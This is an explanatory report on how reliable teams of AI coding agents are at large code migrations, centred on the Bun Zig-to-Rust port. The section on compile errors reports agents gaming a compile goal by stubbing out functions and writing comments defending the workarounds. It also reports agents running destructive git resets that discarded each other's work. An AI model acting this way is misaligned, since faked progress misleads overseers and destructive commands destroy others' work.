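# How reliable are teams of AI coding agents at large code migrations?

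## What is a multi-agent code migration, and what would make one reliable?

A code migration moves a program to a new programming language, framework, library version or build system (the tooling that turns source files into a running program) while keeping its behaviour the same. Companies migrate software when something it depends on changes, such as when a supplier drops support for a language version or a numbering scheme runs out of numbers. Users should notice no difference, except perhaps that the program runs faster or crashes less. In a multi-agent migration, many copies of an AI model translate different parts of the program at the same time, while other software assigns the work and collects the results.

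A small example shows what the translating involves. The function below, a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result, is in the language Python. It finds the whole number halfway between two others, rounding down where necessary:

```python
def midpoint(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2
```

Someone moving it to Rust, a language that companies often choose for its speed and its protection against memory errors, might well write:

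```rust
fn midpoint(a: i64, b: i64) -> i64 {
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

Rust requires the programmer to state what kind of number goes in and comes out (`i64` means a whole number stored in 64 bits), and it writes division with one slash. Both functions return 5 for 3 and 8, but for −3 and −4 the Python function returns −4 and the Rust function returns −3, because Python's `//` rounds down and Rust's `/` rounds towards zero. The Rust version compiles, and it passes any test that uses only positive numbers. To translate the function faithfully, the programmer has to know about this difference and write `(a + b).div_euclid(2)`.

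Real projects have the same problem. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using agents to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The new version had 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks identical in the two languages but behaves differently.

Moving a program between languages like this is a port. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou distinguishes a port from a rewrite from scratch. A port carries over years of small fixes for odd cases that customers found and expresses them in another language, while a rewrite throws them away. Programmers have warned one another against rewrites since a well-known essay by Joel Spolsky in 2000.

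A migration can be a port of one large codebase or a fleet migration, which makes the same kind of change across hundreds or thousands of separate codebases, each with its own owners and quirks. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a system for applying such changes to thousands of software components. A half-finished port is usually of little use because the parts have to run together, whereas a fleet migration that stops halfway has still migrated half the fleet. However, a fleet migration requires many owners to accept changes they never asked for.

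### The machinery

A repository holds a program's files and their history. A programmer records a set of edits in that history as a commit, then opens a pull request to ask the code's owners to read the edits and merge them into the main version. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and reports an error where the code breaks the language's rules. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Continuous integration (CI) servers build the code and run the test suite whenever somebody proposes a change.

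An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads files, edits them, runs commands such as the compiler, and uses the output to choose its next step. Its context is the text available to it at each step, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its commands. Contexts have a size limit, so dividing a large job among several agents lets each one work with only the files it needs. The orchestrator, which can be an ordinary script or another agent, assigns tasks and collects the results. A subagent is an agent that another agent has started, with its own instructions and context. Agents editing the same files at once can overwrite each other's work, so the orchestrator may give them separate worktrees, which are separate working copies of one repository.

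The orchestrator assigns the file containing `midpoint` to one agent. That agent writes the Rust version in its worktree, runs the compiler and commits the result. A second agent, with its own context, looks for differences between the two versions. CI runs the tests, and a person may read the pull request before merging it. Each of these checks is a gate if a change has to pass it before moving on. The rounding fault gets through if the second agent overlooks it and no test includes a negative number.

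### Why migrations suit agents

Anthropic, which sells the coding agent used for the Bun port, gives several reasons in its migration guide why this work suits agents. The work splits into thousands of units, such as files, that agents can translate in parallel. The old code serves as a detailed specification, so nobody has to decide again what the program should do. The compiler and tests report errors automatically, so each failure becomes a new task without a person having to write it down.

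The argument explains why a migration is easier to automate than a new product, where part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as right, but it holds better for some codebases than others. In *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter on Google's engineering practice, Wright notes that automated changes are much easier in languages whose compilers check the type of every value, because the compiler rejects many bad edits before any test runs. An agent porting code into Python gets less of that help than one porting into Rust.

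The old program is also an awkward specification, because much of its behaviour is undocumented. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), an overview of recent rewrites, observes that this is the behaviour that agents miss. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* that source files also cannot show some facts a migration needs, such as which language version runs in production or which scripts anyone still uses.

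### Measuring reliability

The simplest measure of a migration's reliability is the number of regressions after release. Only known regressions can be counted, so the number depends on how many people use the program and how long they have had to find faults.

A team can judge a migration earlier by estimating what share of the required behaviour the new code preserves, usually by running the old program's tests against it. That estimate covers only the behaviour the tests check. Bun's new version passed its entire test suite, which makes over a million individual checks, before Sumner merged it, but the tests missed the 19 regressions.

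An obvious measure of a fleet migration is the share of changes that owners accept, which depends on both the quality of the code and the owners' priorities. At Bloomberg, owners accepted 729 of 2,333 pull requests, or 31%, but most of the unmerged requests had received no decision.

Another measure is how many human hours a migration saves. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, count a migration as a success only if AI saves at least half the time for the whole job, including finding the places to change, reviewing the edits and rolling them out. This is a better standard than the share of code a model wrote, because reviewing a model's code can easily take as long as writing it by hand. But hardly anyone repeats a migration by hand for comparison, so most reported savings rest on an engineer's guess at how long the manual work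 would have taken. Sumner thinks the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year. Corchero and colleagues estimate that a manual migration takes one or two person-days per repository, and they acknowledge that the estimate comes from the team that built the system.

Variation between runs of the same pipeline gets less attention than any other measure of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple score for it. Each task is run several times, and if a fraction p of the runs succeed, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds in nine runs out of ten, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them.

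The score distinguishes between pipelines with the same average success rate. Suppose two pipelines each migrate half of a company's repositories correctly. If one succeeds on the same half every time, the company can learn which repositories those are and give the rest to people, but if the other succeeds on a different half each time, people have to check every result. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in average success had brought only small gains in reliability. Their reliability score is broader and also covers how well agents cope with disturbances and whether their stated confidence matches their results.

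Variation between runs has already changed the approach to at least one migration. Corchero and colleagues first had a model sort packages into categories, but dropped this partly because the model could put the same package in different categories on different runs. A company that ports its codebase only once never observes this variation.

### The arithmetic of scale

Bun had 1,448 Zig files to translate. Suppose each translated file has a 1% chance of containing a fault that every check misses. The expected number of faulty files is then 1,448 × 0.01, or about 14. If the faults are independent, the chance that no file has one is 0.99^1,448, or about one in two million. For a 50% chance of a port with no such faults, the rate would have to fall to about one faulty file in 2,100.

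The 1% is only an illustration, but it is close to the 1.3 per hundred given by 19 known regressions across 1,448 files. It is the rate at which agents introduce faults multiplied by the share of those faults that the checks miss. If agents introduce a fault into one file in ten, and the checks miss one fault in ten, the result is 1%. One more check that catches nine-tenths of the remaining faults would reduce the expected count from 14 to between one and two. To do that, it has to catch faults the existing checks miss, so a second reviewer that overlooks the same rounding difference as the first would not help.

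The independence assumption is doubtful because the agents usually work from one rulebook, a shared document that tells them how to translate each pattern in the old code. If the rulebook equates Python's `//` with Rust's `/`, every file that relies on rounding down may go wrong in the same way. Suppose faults come only from rules, and there are 100 rules, each governing its own 14 or 15 files. Each rule has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule makes all its files faulty. The expected number of faulty files is still about 14, but the chance of having none is now 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

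Faults that come in batches are in some ways easier to deal with than scattered ones. One correction to the rule fixes them all, and a small trial has a fair chance of exposing a faulty rule that applies widely, though it can easily miss a rare one. If a rule applies to half the files, a trial on three files chosen at random will involve it 87.5% of the time, compared with 14% for a rule that applies to one file in twenty. According to Anthropic, a three-file trial before the main Bun translation revealed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the codebase.

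Fleet migrations carry the same risk, with worse consequences, because one bad template or a gap in the checks can affect many teams' software at once. Corchero and colleagues never let a model take over the checking, reasoning that one missed error could harm hundreds of repositories.

### From fixed rules to language models

Automated migration is older than language models. The simplest method searches for a pattern of text and replaces it. Better tools analyse the structure of the code first, so they can tell a function's name from the same word in a comment. *Advances in Semantic Patching for HPC-oriented Refactorings with Coccinelle* (2025) describes Coccinelle, which Linux kernel developers rely on for complex changes. They write the lines to remove and add, with placeholders that let one description match many places. Google built comparable tools and a system that splits a huge change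 into pieces small enough to test and review separately. Wright reports that the largest changes touched millions of references. The engineers' rule of thumb was that learning the tools took less effort than editing by hand once a change needed more than 500 edits.

A fixed rule has an advantage over a model because it gives the same output every time, but somebody has to foresee each case. InfoQ (2026) reports that Spotify's scripts could open pull requests across thousands of repositories, but left a long tail of complicated migrations that the company later gave to agents.

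*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of rule-based migration with an imaginary toy shop that numbers its toys with 32-bit integers, which stop at 2,147,483,647. The shop has to switch to 64 bits before the numbers run out. A text search for the code that reads a toy's number finds many places that need no change. It also fails to flag the figure 31 in a line that inspects the number's first bit, although that figure has to become 63. Google had real identifiers with this problem, and developers took about two years to migrate one of them by hand.

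Ziftci and colleagues built a system that ran every night. It traced references to an identifier through Google's codebase, up to five steps away, and passed each affected file to a version of Google's Gemini model with a short instruction in English. The model's output varied even on identical inputs, so the system made three attempts at each file and picked one of the successful ones at random. It then ran a series of checks, starting with those that needed the least computing. The early checks discarded edits that changed only the spacing or left the file in a form a parser couldn't read, and one prompted the model to judge whether the change had been necessary. The last two compiled the code and ran the tests. Any file that failed went to a developer.

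Over twelve months, three developers used the system for 39 migrations, with a total of 595 code changes. The model wrote 36% of the changes alone and another 38% that people then edited, and people wrote the remaining 26%. The developers estimated that the whole job took half as long as before, but nobody timed it, and their feedback had helped shape the system. The study mainly measured how many characters the model and people edited, which tracks labour but is weak evidence about faults in production.

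This was the state of the art at the time, and Nikolov and colleagues applied a similar toolkit to other jobs at Google. In three months, the toolkit moved 5,359 test files to a newer testing library, and about 87% of the model's code went in unchanged. The bottleneck was engineers' review speed, so the team limited how many changes it produced each week. The toolkit could also send a failed build or test back to the model for repair, which is most of what an agent's loop does. In May 2026, Sumner ran that kind of loop with about 64 agents at a time and merged more than a million lines of new code after 11 days.

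## How did one million-line port run, from the first rules to release?

Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, did much of the port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic sells. The fullest accounts of the project therefore come from people with an interest in its success, but the code and its history are public, and outsiders have examined both.

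Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of memory faults. In Zig, the programmer has to write the instruction that releases memory when the program no longer needs it. If the programmer forgets, the program slowly fills the machine's memory. Releasing the same memory twice, or reading it after release, can crash the program or open a security hole. Bun has to combine Zig's manual system with JavaScript's automatic one, and Sumner blames that combination for many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust releases memory automatically when the code that owns it finishes, and its compiler rejects most code that would use the memory after that.

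Sumner decided at the start that the agents would port all 535,496 lines of Zig at once, because a half-ported program needs temporary code to connect its halves. He also decided that they would keep the new code close enough to the old for Bun's programmers to recognise it, and leave more natural Rust for later. Bun's great advantage was that its tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions.

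### The rulebook, the table of lifetimes and the trial

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a rulebook called `PORTING.md`. Gergely Orosz reports in the newsletter *The Pulse* that it was about 600 lines long and banned several popular Rust libraries for networking and parallel work, because Bun manages these itself. Another rule he cites let agents rearrange lines to satisfy the borrow checker, the part of Rust's compiler that prevents conflicting references to the same value, as long as they left a note. They could not use raw pointers (bare memory addresses, which the borrow checker ignores) just to avoid its errors. According to Anthropic, eight subagents then reviewed the rulebook, each for a different kind of common mistake.

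The rulebook's general patterns were not enough to decide how long each piece of memory should last. Rust sometimes requires the programmer to state this as a "lifetime", but Zig has no notation for it. Sumner had agents read every field of every data structure in Bun, trace how the program used it, and propose a lifetime for the difficult ones. Two more agents looked for flaws in each proposal, and the results went into a table, `LIFETIMES.tsv`, for the translating agents to consult. Without it, agents translating different files could easily have disagreed about which file should release the same memory. A final review checked for contradictions between the rulebook and the table, and Sumner read both.

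The accounts of the three-file trial differ a little. Sumner describes one agent translating each file, two reviewing it and a fourth applying their suggestions. Anthropic describes two translations of the same three files, one following the rulebook and one in the style of a senior Rust engineer, with another agent turning the differences into new rules. Its guide recommends throwing the trial files away, since the trial's purpose is to correct the rules.

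### Sixty-four agents in four working copies

Nearly every later stage used the same kind of four-agent team. An implementer wrote or repaired some code, two reviewers independently looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fixer applied their findings. At the peak, 64 agents worked in 16 of these teams, with four teams in each of four worktrees. Sumner ran about 50 workflows of this kind over the 11 days.

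During the trial, the reviewers compared each Rust file with its Zig original and with the rulebook. Sumner's illustration of a later review shows a narrower view: the reviewer received only the change itself, without the implementer's reasoning, and an instruction to assume that the code was wrong. One fault that a reviewer caught was in code like this, which closes a connection to another program:

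```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

The code compiled and looked plausible. However, `close` passes the pipe's address to a C library, which keeps it briefly and then calls `on_pipe_close` to free the memory. Rust automatically frees `pipe` as soon as the block ends, so the library is left with the address of freed memory, and its callback then frees that memory again. The fix, `Box::leak(pipe).close(...)`, stops Rust from freeing `pipe` and leaves that to the callback. Automatic freeing was a main reason for choosing Rust, but here it caused the kind of bug Sumner wanted to avoid.

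The main translation went wrong within about two minutes. One agent ran `git stash`, which removes uncommitted edits from the working copy and stores them. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings stored edits back, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits. These are ordinary commands for a programmer working alone, but the agents shared one working copy, so each command affected everybody's edits. A separate worktree for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner instead had Claude change the workflow's instructions. The new instructions banned every git command except one that commits a specific file, as well as `cargo`, Rust's build tool, and anything else slow. The agents then stopped undoing one another's edits but worked too slowly, so Sumner divided them among four worktrees.

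At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. In the busiest hour, on 6 May, they made 695 commits. Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk's speed limit, so at times one agent's text search saturated the disk and everything froze for minutes. By the end of this stage two agents had reviewed every line, but none of the code worked yet.

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's analysis of the commit history, tries to measure how much a person contributed. Of the 6,755 commits, it treats 88 as the human decisions because they carry the time zone of Sumner's own computer. But a time zone only identifies the machine that made the commit. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude alter the workflows, and little of that would appear in this count.

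### Sixteen thousand errors as a work queue

Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. To make the Rust version build faster, Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 crates, which Rust compiles separately. Crates cannot depend on one another in a circle, but many parts of Bun did. Sumner had tried to remove these circular dependencies beforehand, but too many remained. He therefore used one workflow to decide where each piece of the affected code belonged and another to move it there.

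Once the circular dependencies were gone, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The orchestrating script ran `cargo check` once for each crate, which finds errors without building the program, and saved them to a file, grouped by source file. The teams then worked through the list without running the compiler again, so they didn't get in each other's way. Orosz reports that the agents worked on the errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the Bun team slept.

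After Sumner mentioned the 16,000 errors on the forum Hacker News, one reader asked how many of them were independent, since a single wrong reference can cause an error in every function that uses it. The figure counts all the errors waiting to be fixed, and the number of separate mistakes was probably much smaller.

The wording of the task caused another false start. Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and agents began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name and inputs but do no real work. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule instead of repairing the stubs by hand. They had to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The stubs and the comments stopped within a few hours.

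### From a version number to the full test suite

A smoke test checks only that a program starts and does something simple, which for Bun meant printing its version number. At first the compiled pieces would not link into one program, and when they did, the program crashed immediately. Once Bun could run a single test file, a workflow went through Bun's commands one by one, saved a record of each crash, and gave the records to the teams of four.

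The agents then ran the real tests, about 100 randomly chosen files at a time. According to Anthropic, only one process, the build daemon, could rebuild Bun at this stage. It collected the agents' patches, built Bun once with all of them, and reran the affected tests, so dozens of agents didn't each have to start a build that took minutes.

The tests then overwhelmed the machine. Some of Bun's stress tests open every available network connection, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Asking the agents to be careful was not enough, so Sumner used a Linux feature to cap the memory and processor time of a group of programs and isolate their processes. This fix worked less well than the other two, and the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

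The last stage ran the tests on CI servers for Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. After two days, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Linux passed completely a day and a half later, and Windows passed last, on 11 May. Agents continued to change the code, and Sumner's chart then shows three builds that passed on all six platforms, followed by more failures. The build that Sumner merged on 14 May also passed on all six, but the four before it in the chart had failed on every platform.

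Some of that variation may have come from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on identical code. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* lists some branches in which agents stabilised such tests and others in which they searched for differences between the Zig and Rust versions. Several consecutive clean builds of the same code would have been stronger evidence than a single one.

Sumner gives these totals for three of the platforms:

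| Platform | Test files | Tests | Individual checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debian 13 (Linux), x64 | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14, ARM | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019, x64 | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and tried some commands by hand. The merge made the Rust code Bun's main version. Sumner felt confident enough to commit to the port, but not yet to release it.

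A Hacker News reader accused the project of changing the tests to make them pass. Sumner replied that the merge had not deleted any test files, skipped any existing tests or removed any checks from them. The merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and most of the added lines were new tests. Sumner was right that no existing tests were skipped, but five of the new ones were marked to be skipped because they recorded bugs in the port that were known but still unfixed when he merged it.

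One of the changed tests checks that Bun reports an error on extremely deep nesting instead of crashing. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so 25,000 levels no longer triggered the error, and the new test uses 200,000. That change seems legitimate. The critic also reasonably replied that putting the test changes in a separate pull request would have made them much easier for outsiders to check.

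### The bill

Before the merge, the agents wrote 690 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They read 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input and another 72 billion that the system had stored from earlier steps. At Anthropic's public prices, all this comes to about $165,000, or 16 cents for each of the 1,009,272 lines the merge added. The agents wrote nearly 700 tokens per added line. A line of code takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews, repairs and code that other agents later replaced.

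The figure leaves out Sumner's time and all the work after the merge. Willison (2026), an independent developer who follows these tools closely, notes that Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens. Another company would have to risk the money without knowing whether the port would succeed. Orosz thinks a team attempting a similar port would also need a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase well, and Bun had both.

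### What the tests missed

Sumner's post describes four of the 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. The clearest example involves an assertion, a line that checks something the programmer believes must be true. In simplified form, the Zig code was:

```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected_index);
```

An agent translated it as:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected_index);
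```

The line does two jobs. It adds a file to a list, and then checks the file's position there. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so Zig always carries out the insertion before calling it. Rust's `debug_assert!` exists only in debug builds, the slower versions that programmers use while developing. In a release build, the compiler removes the whole line, including the insertion. A safe translation separates the two jobs:

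```rust
let index = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(index == expected_index);
```

Bun uses this list to update a web page while a programmer edits its code. Without the insertion, updates failed in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. Debug builds worked correctly, so only a test on a release build could have caught the fault, and that test would have had to edit the right kind of file in the right kind of React project.

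A second regression began as an unfinished piece of work. Bun keeps long file names in a list, and when the list fills up, it puts further names in overflow blocks. The Zig code gave each block room for 2,048 names. An agent wrote this instead, with a comment explaining that a later phase would supply the proper value:

```rust
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

No later phase did. The main list holds 8,192 names and there is room for 4,095 blocks, so reducing each block from 2,048 names to 64 lowered the limit from about 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit and triggered an old bug that the agents had copied from Zig, in which the code used a position just beyond the end of a table. On Linux and macOS, the Zig version had been built without checks for this and would have written into neighbouring memory. The Rust version had the checks, so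 the program stopped instead.

A test would have had to load more than 270,000 long file names to expose the smaller limit. Searching the finished code for comments about unfinished work would have been an easier way to find it. The reviewers' rule against long justifications did not help either, because the placeholder had only a short note.

The other two were smaller. One made Bun crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the last byte. The second printed a stray "r" after package names, so `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`.

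### The critics

Andrew Kelley's *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, and much of the post is about that relationship, but its technical objections deserve an answer. In the best of them, Kelley doubts that the test suite would catch the faults in a million lines of unreviewed code, because the Zig version had passed the same suite and Sumner still complained of constant bugs in it.

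The 19 regressions confirm that Kelley is right about the suite. But a port only has to be no worse than the program it replaces, and passing the same tests is reasonable evidence of that for the behaviour they cover. Two agents had also reviewed each line, and Sumner read many files beside their Zig originals and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences. Still, no person read all the code before the merge. At 500 lines an hour, that would have taken one reader about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

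Kelley also disputes Sumner's account of Bun's earlier testing. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing Bun, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, while Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that it did no fuzzing. Both could be right about different periods, because Bun's public code was not connected to a fuzzing tool until November 2025. After the port, the team began to fuzz every parser in Bun, the parts that read code and data files. By July, this fuzzing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes, although Sumner does not say how many of those faults were new.

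Some of the benefits that Sumner lists owe little to Rust. Kelley points out that Zig also supports the optimisation that made Bun 2–5% faster, and that much of the reduction in Bun's size came from separate engineering work. Sumner's own figures support the point about size, since the Linux version shrank by about 18 MB, from 88 to 70, and the initial port accounted for 6.8 MB of that. The case for crediting Rust with better memory handling is stronger. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Sumner says an earlier attempt to fix this leak in Zig was abandoned partly because Zig lacks Rust's automatic release of memory.

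Other programmers objected to the amount of `unsafe` code. This Rust keyword marks code that can do things the compiler cannot verify, such as following a raw pointer. In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a discussion that tuananh opened on the forum Lobsters, one participant regretted that the port seemed to use it heavily. Another, who was converting several large C and C++ programs to Rust, replied that such ports always begin this way because the original code was not organised around Rust's rules.

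In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, or roughly 4%, were in `unsafe` blocks. Sumner says that 78% of the blocks are a single line, usually a pointer from C++ or a call into a C library. The share should fall as the team reworks the code, but it cannot reach zero while Bun depends on those libraries. The risk also extends somewhat beyond those lines, because a mistake in an `unsafe` block can corrupt memory that safe code uses. But all of the Zig code lacked Rust's guarantees, and nothing in it marked the dangerous places.

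The two sides' claims about compile times are hard to compare. Kelley says that the Zig compiler, which is about the size of the old Bun, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after an edit, and he asks how long the new Bun takes. Sumner had said in May that the new version took about as long to compile as the old one did with Bun's own modified Zig compiler, and less time than the old one would have taken with the standard compiler. A reader on Hacker News called this misleading because Bun used an outdated version of Zig that lacked the newest improvements. Sumner gave no times in seconds, so his statement doesn't answer Kelley's question.

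### Release and after

Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before its stable release. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison checked a personal copy of Claude Code and found the number of an unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

Prisma, a database company, also ran the new version in its hosting service. One of its engineers told Sumner that the port had fixed memory leaks and a failure to reconnect after a pause. In its own report, Prisma said its engineers found the Rust code easier to contribute to, but warned that after the merge people still had to audit the unsafe code, review the translation and rework poorly written Rust.

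The stable version came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 additional passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, but the team attributes much of this to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules its cleanup, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the port. The reduction in size also looked less impressive than it had in July. The main Linux version shrank by 13%, while the macOS versions grew by about 1 MB.

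Users found more problems over the following weeks. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues on 4 September but also introduced new faults. The notes for Bun 1.4.2 describe one that stopped programs using the web framework Elysia from loading, and another that kept memory in use for too long. Version 1.4.2 also fixed a hang in a library for the chat service Discord, several rare crashes, and a case in which Bun closed the same file twice. The two new faults date from after the port, so they are evidence about Bun's ordinary development. The notes do not give the origin of the other problems, which could have come from the translation, new features or the old Zig code.

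This makes the figure of 19 regressions hard to update. Sumner published it in July, when the Rust version's users were mainly people running Claude Code, Prisma's service or Bun's preview builds. The stable release exposed the port to many more kinds of project, but the reports after August still describe individual faults, not a general breakdown. Paul Dix, a developer Willison quoted a week after the release, called it mind-blowing that software produced this way was running reliably on millions of machines. Dix acknowledged the usual objection, that the agents had the old program to compare against, but thought it understated the achievement.

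## How else can the work be divided, and do several agents do better than one?

Sumner had agents port all of Bun at once, using scripts to assign the files and a rulebook, written in advance, to cover most shared decisions. Other teams have replaced one component at a time, run the whole migration several times and kept only the last result, or had some agents plan the work of others. However a team divides the work, it has to decide who chooses what an agent does next, which files each agent may change, how agents learn of decisions made elsewhere, and how they share a slow build.

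### One component at a time

In 2026, GitHub moved the runtime of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime manages a user's session, sends requests to the language model and runs the tools that the model calls. Copilot's command-line tool, VS Code and Visual Studio all depend on it. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and GitHub kept releasing new versions in the meantime.

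GitHub accepted the temporary connecting code that Sumner had wanted to avoid, and joined the two halves through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript call compiled code. If the runtime had contained a TypeScript version of the `midpoint` function, a programmer could have replaced its body with a call to Rust:

```typescript
import { midpoint as rustMidpoint } from "./native";

export function midpoint(a: number, b: number): number {
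  return rustMidpoint(a, b);
}
```

The rest of the program still calls `midpoint`, but Rust now does the calculation. If the Rust version is wrong, the team can restore the old function without changing the code that calls it. Once no TypeScript calls the function, the team can delete the wrapper too.

The connection can introduce its own faults, because values must be converted as they cross it. JavaScript's ordinary numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, while Rust's `i64` goes about a thousand times higher. A very large identifier could therefore come back slightly altered, even though the code on each side is correct.

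In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. As with Bun, this is the judgement of the person who led the port.

GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the code that lets other programs use the runtime. The agents' tokens cost roughly $120,000 for more than 800,000 lines of Rust, or at most 15 cents a line. Bun's port cost 16 cents a line, and neither figure includes salaries.

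Jovanović points out that no person read all of the new code. Splitting the port into 128 pull requests still left an average of about 6,250 lines in each. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 12 or 13 hours to read one and 1,600 hours to read the whole port, while a person working full time has about 580 hours in 14.5 weeks.

The main safety advantage of a gradual port is therefore that each component can go into use before the next one arrives. If something breaks after a release, the developers can look first at the components that changed in it, whereas Bun's developers had a million new lines to consider. But the old program keeps changing during a gradual port. The rest of Toub's team greatly expanded the runtime during those months, so the port had to include the new features as well as the old ones. Bun's port took only 11 days, so its code had much less time to change.

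A gradual port also needs a program that divides cleanly into parts. Danjou ported a Python command-line tool one command at a time, in more than 40 pull requests. Dividing it by command was natural because users run each command separately. Bun would have been harder to divide because so many of its parts had circular dependencies.

Microsoft similarly moved the runtime of Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office work, from Python to Rust while the product was in use. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) gives an extreme example of the team's pace. On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the product's backend, or one every three and a half minutes for each engineer over an eight-hour day. They could not have read all the changes closely. Automated checks and agent reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones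 and those on which the reviewers disagreed. The agents could propose changes but could not decide what was allowed, so the engineers kept control mainly by writing the specifications and limits.

### Discarding whole runs

Anthropic describes a second port alongside Bun's. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, wanted to speed up the release of an internal Python tool that took about eight minutes to build for each platform, or half an hour for all of them. He used hundreds of agents to port it to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The same build step now takes about two seconds, and the program starts six times as fast.

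Krieger wanted a new design rather than a close copy, so his rulebook was a design document. The new files no longer corresponded to the old ones, so he could not run a three-file trial like Sumner's. Instead, reviewers looked for flaws in the document, and then the agents carried out the entire migration. Krieger revised the rules and the workflow based on the result, threw the code away and started again. He kept the output of the third run.

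A complete run also reveals decisions that nobody knew they had to make. For example, Python lets a function accept any object that has the right operations, while TypeScript code normally states what the object must contain. Finding out what a Python function accepts can mean reading every place that calls it. Sumner listed such gaps before translating, while Krieger had the agents translate first and then audited the result to find them.

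Discarding was affordable because the project was small. Its main portion used 27 million tokens, while Bun's agents wrote 690 million. Krieger also gave the translation to 12 subagents running Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Anthropic recommends keeping the larger models for reviewing and for writing rules that other agents follow.

The choice between discarding code and repairing it depends on where the fault came from and how much work has gone into the code since. Suppose a wrong rule has spoiled 200 files. If agents repair each file separately and succeed 95% of the time, 10 files remain wrong. If they instead correct the rule and translate all 200 files again, that fault should almost disappear, but the new translations may contain other faults. At one unnoticed fault per hundred files, the new run would add about two, so translating again would be better than repairing.

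Discarding the translated files makes less sense once agents have run the program and fixed other faults in them. If each of those 200 files contains one later correction that the rulebook doesn't record, translating them again loses 200 corrections, and the tests or reviewers have to find all those faults again. Discarding is therefore best early on, or when every correction has been added to the rulebook.

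In Anthropic's method, when a reviewer finds the same mistake in several files, somebody adds a sentence to the rulebook and the agents translate the affected batch again, instead of patching the files by hand. A script identifies the remaining work by checking which translated files exist on disk, so deleting a batch puts it back in the queue, and an interrupted migration can resume where it stopped. However, the script doesn't check whether a file's contents are right, so it counts even a stub as finished. Later checks have to catch these errors.

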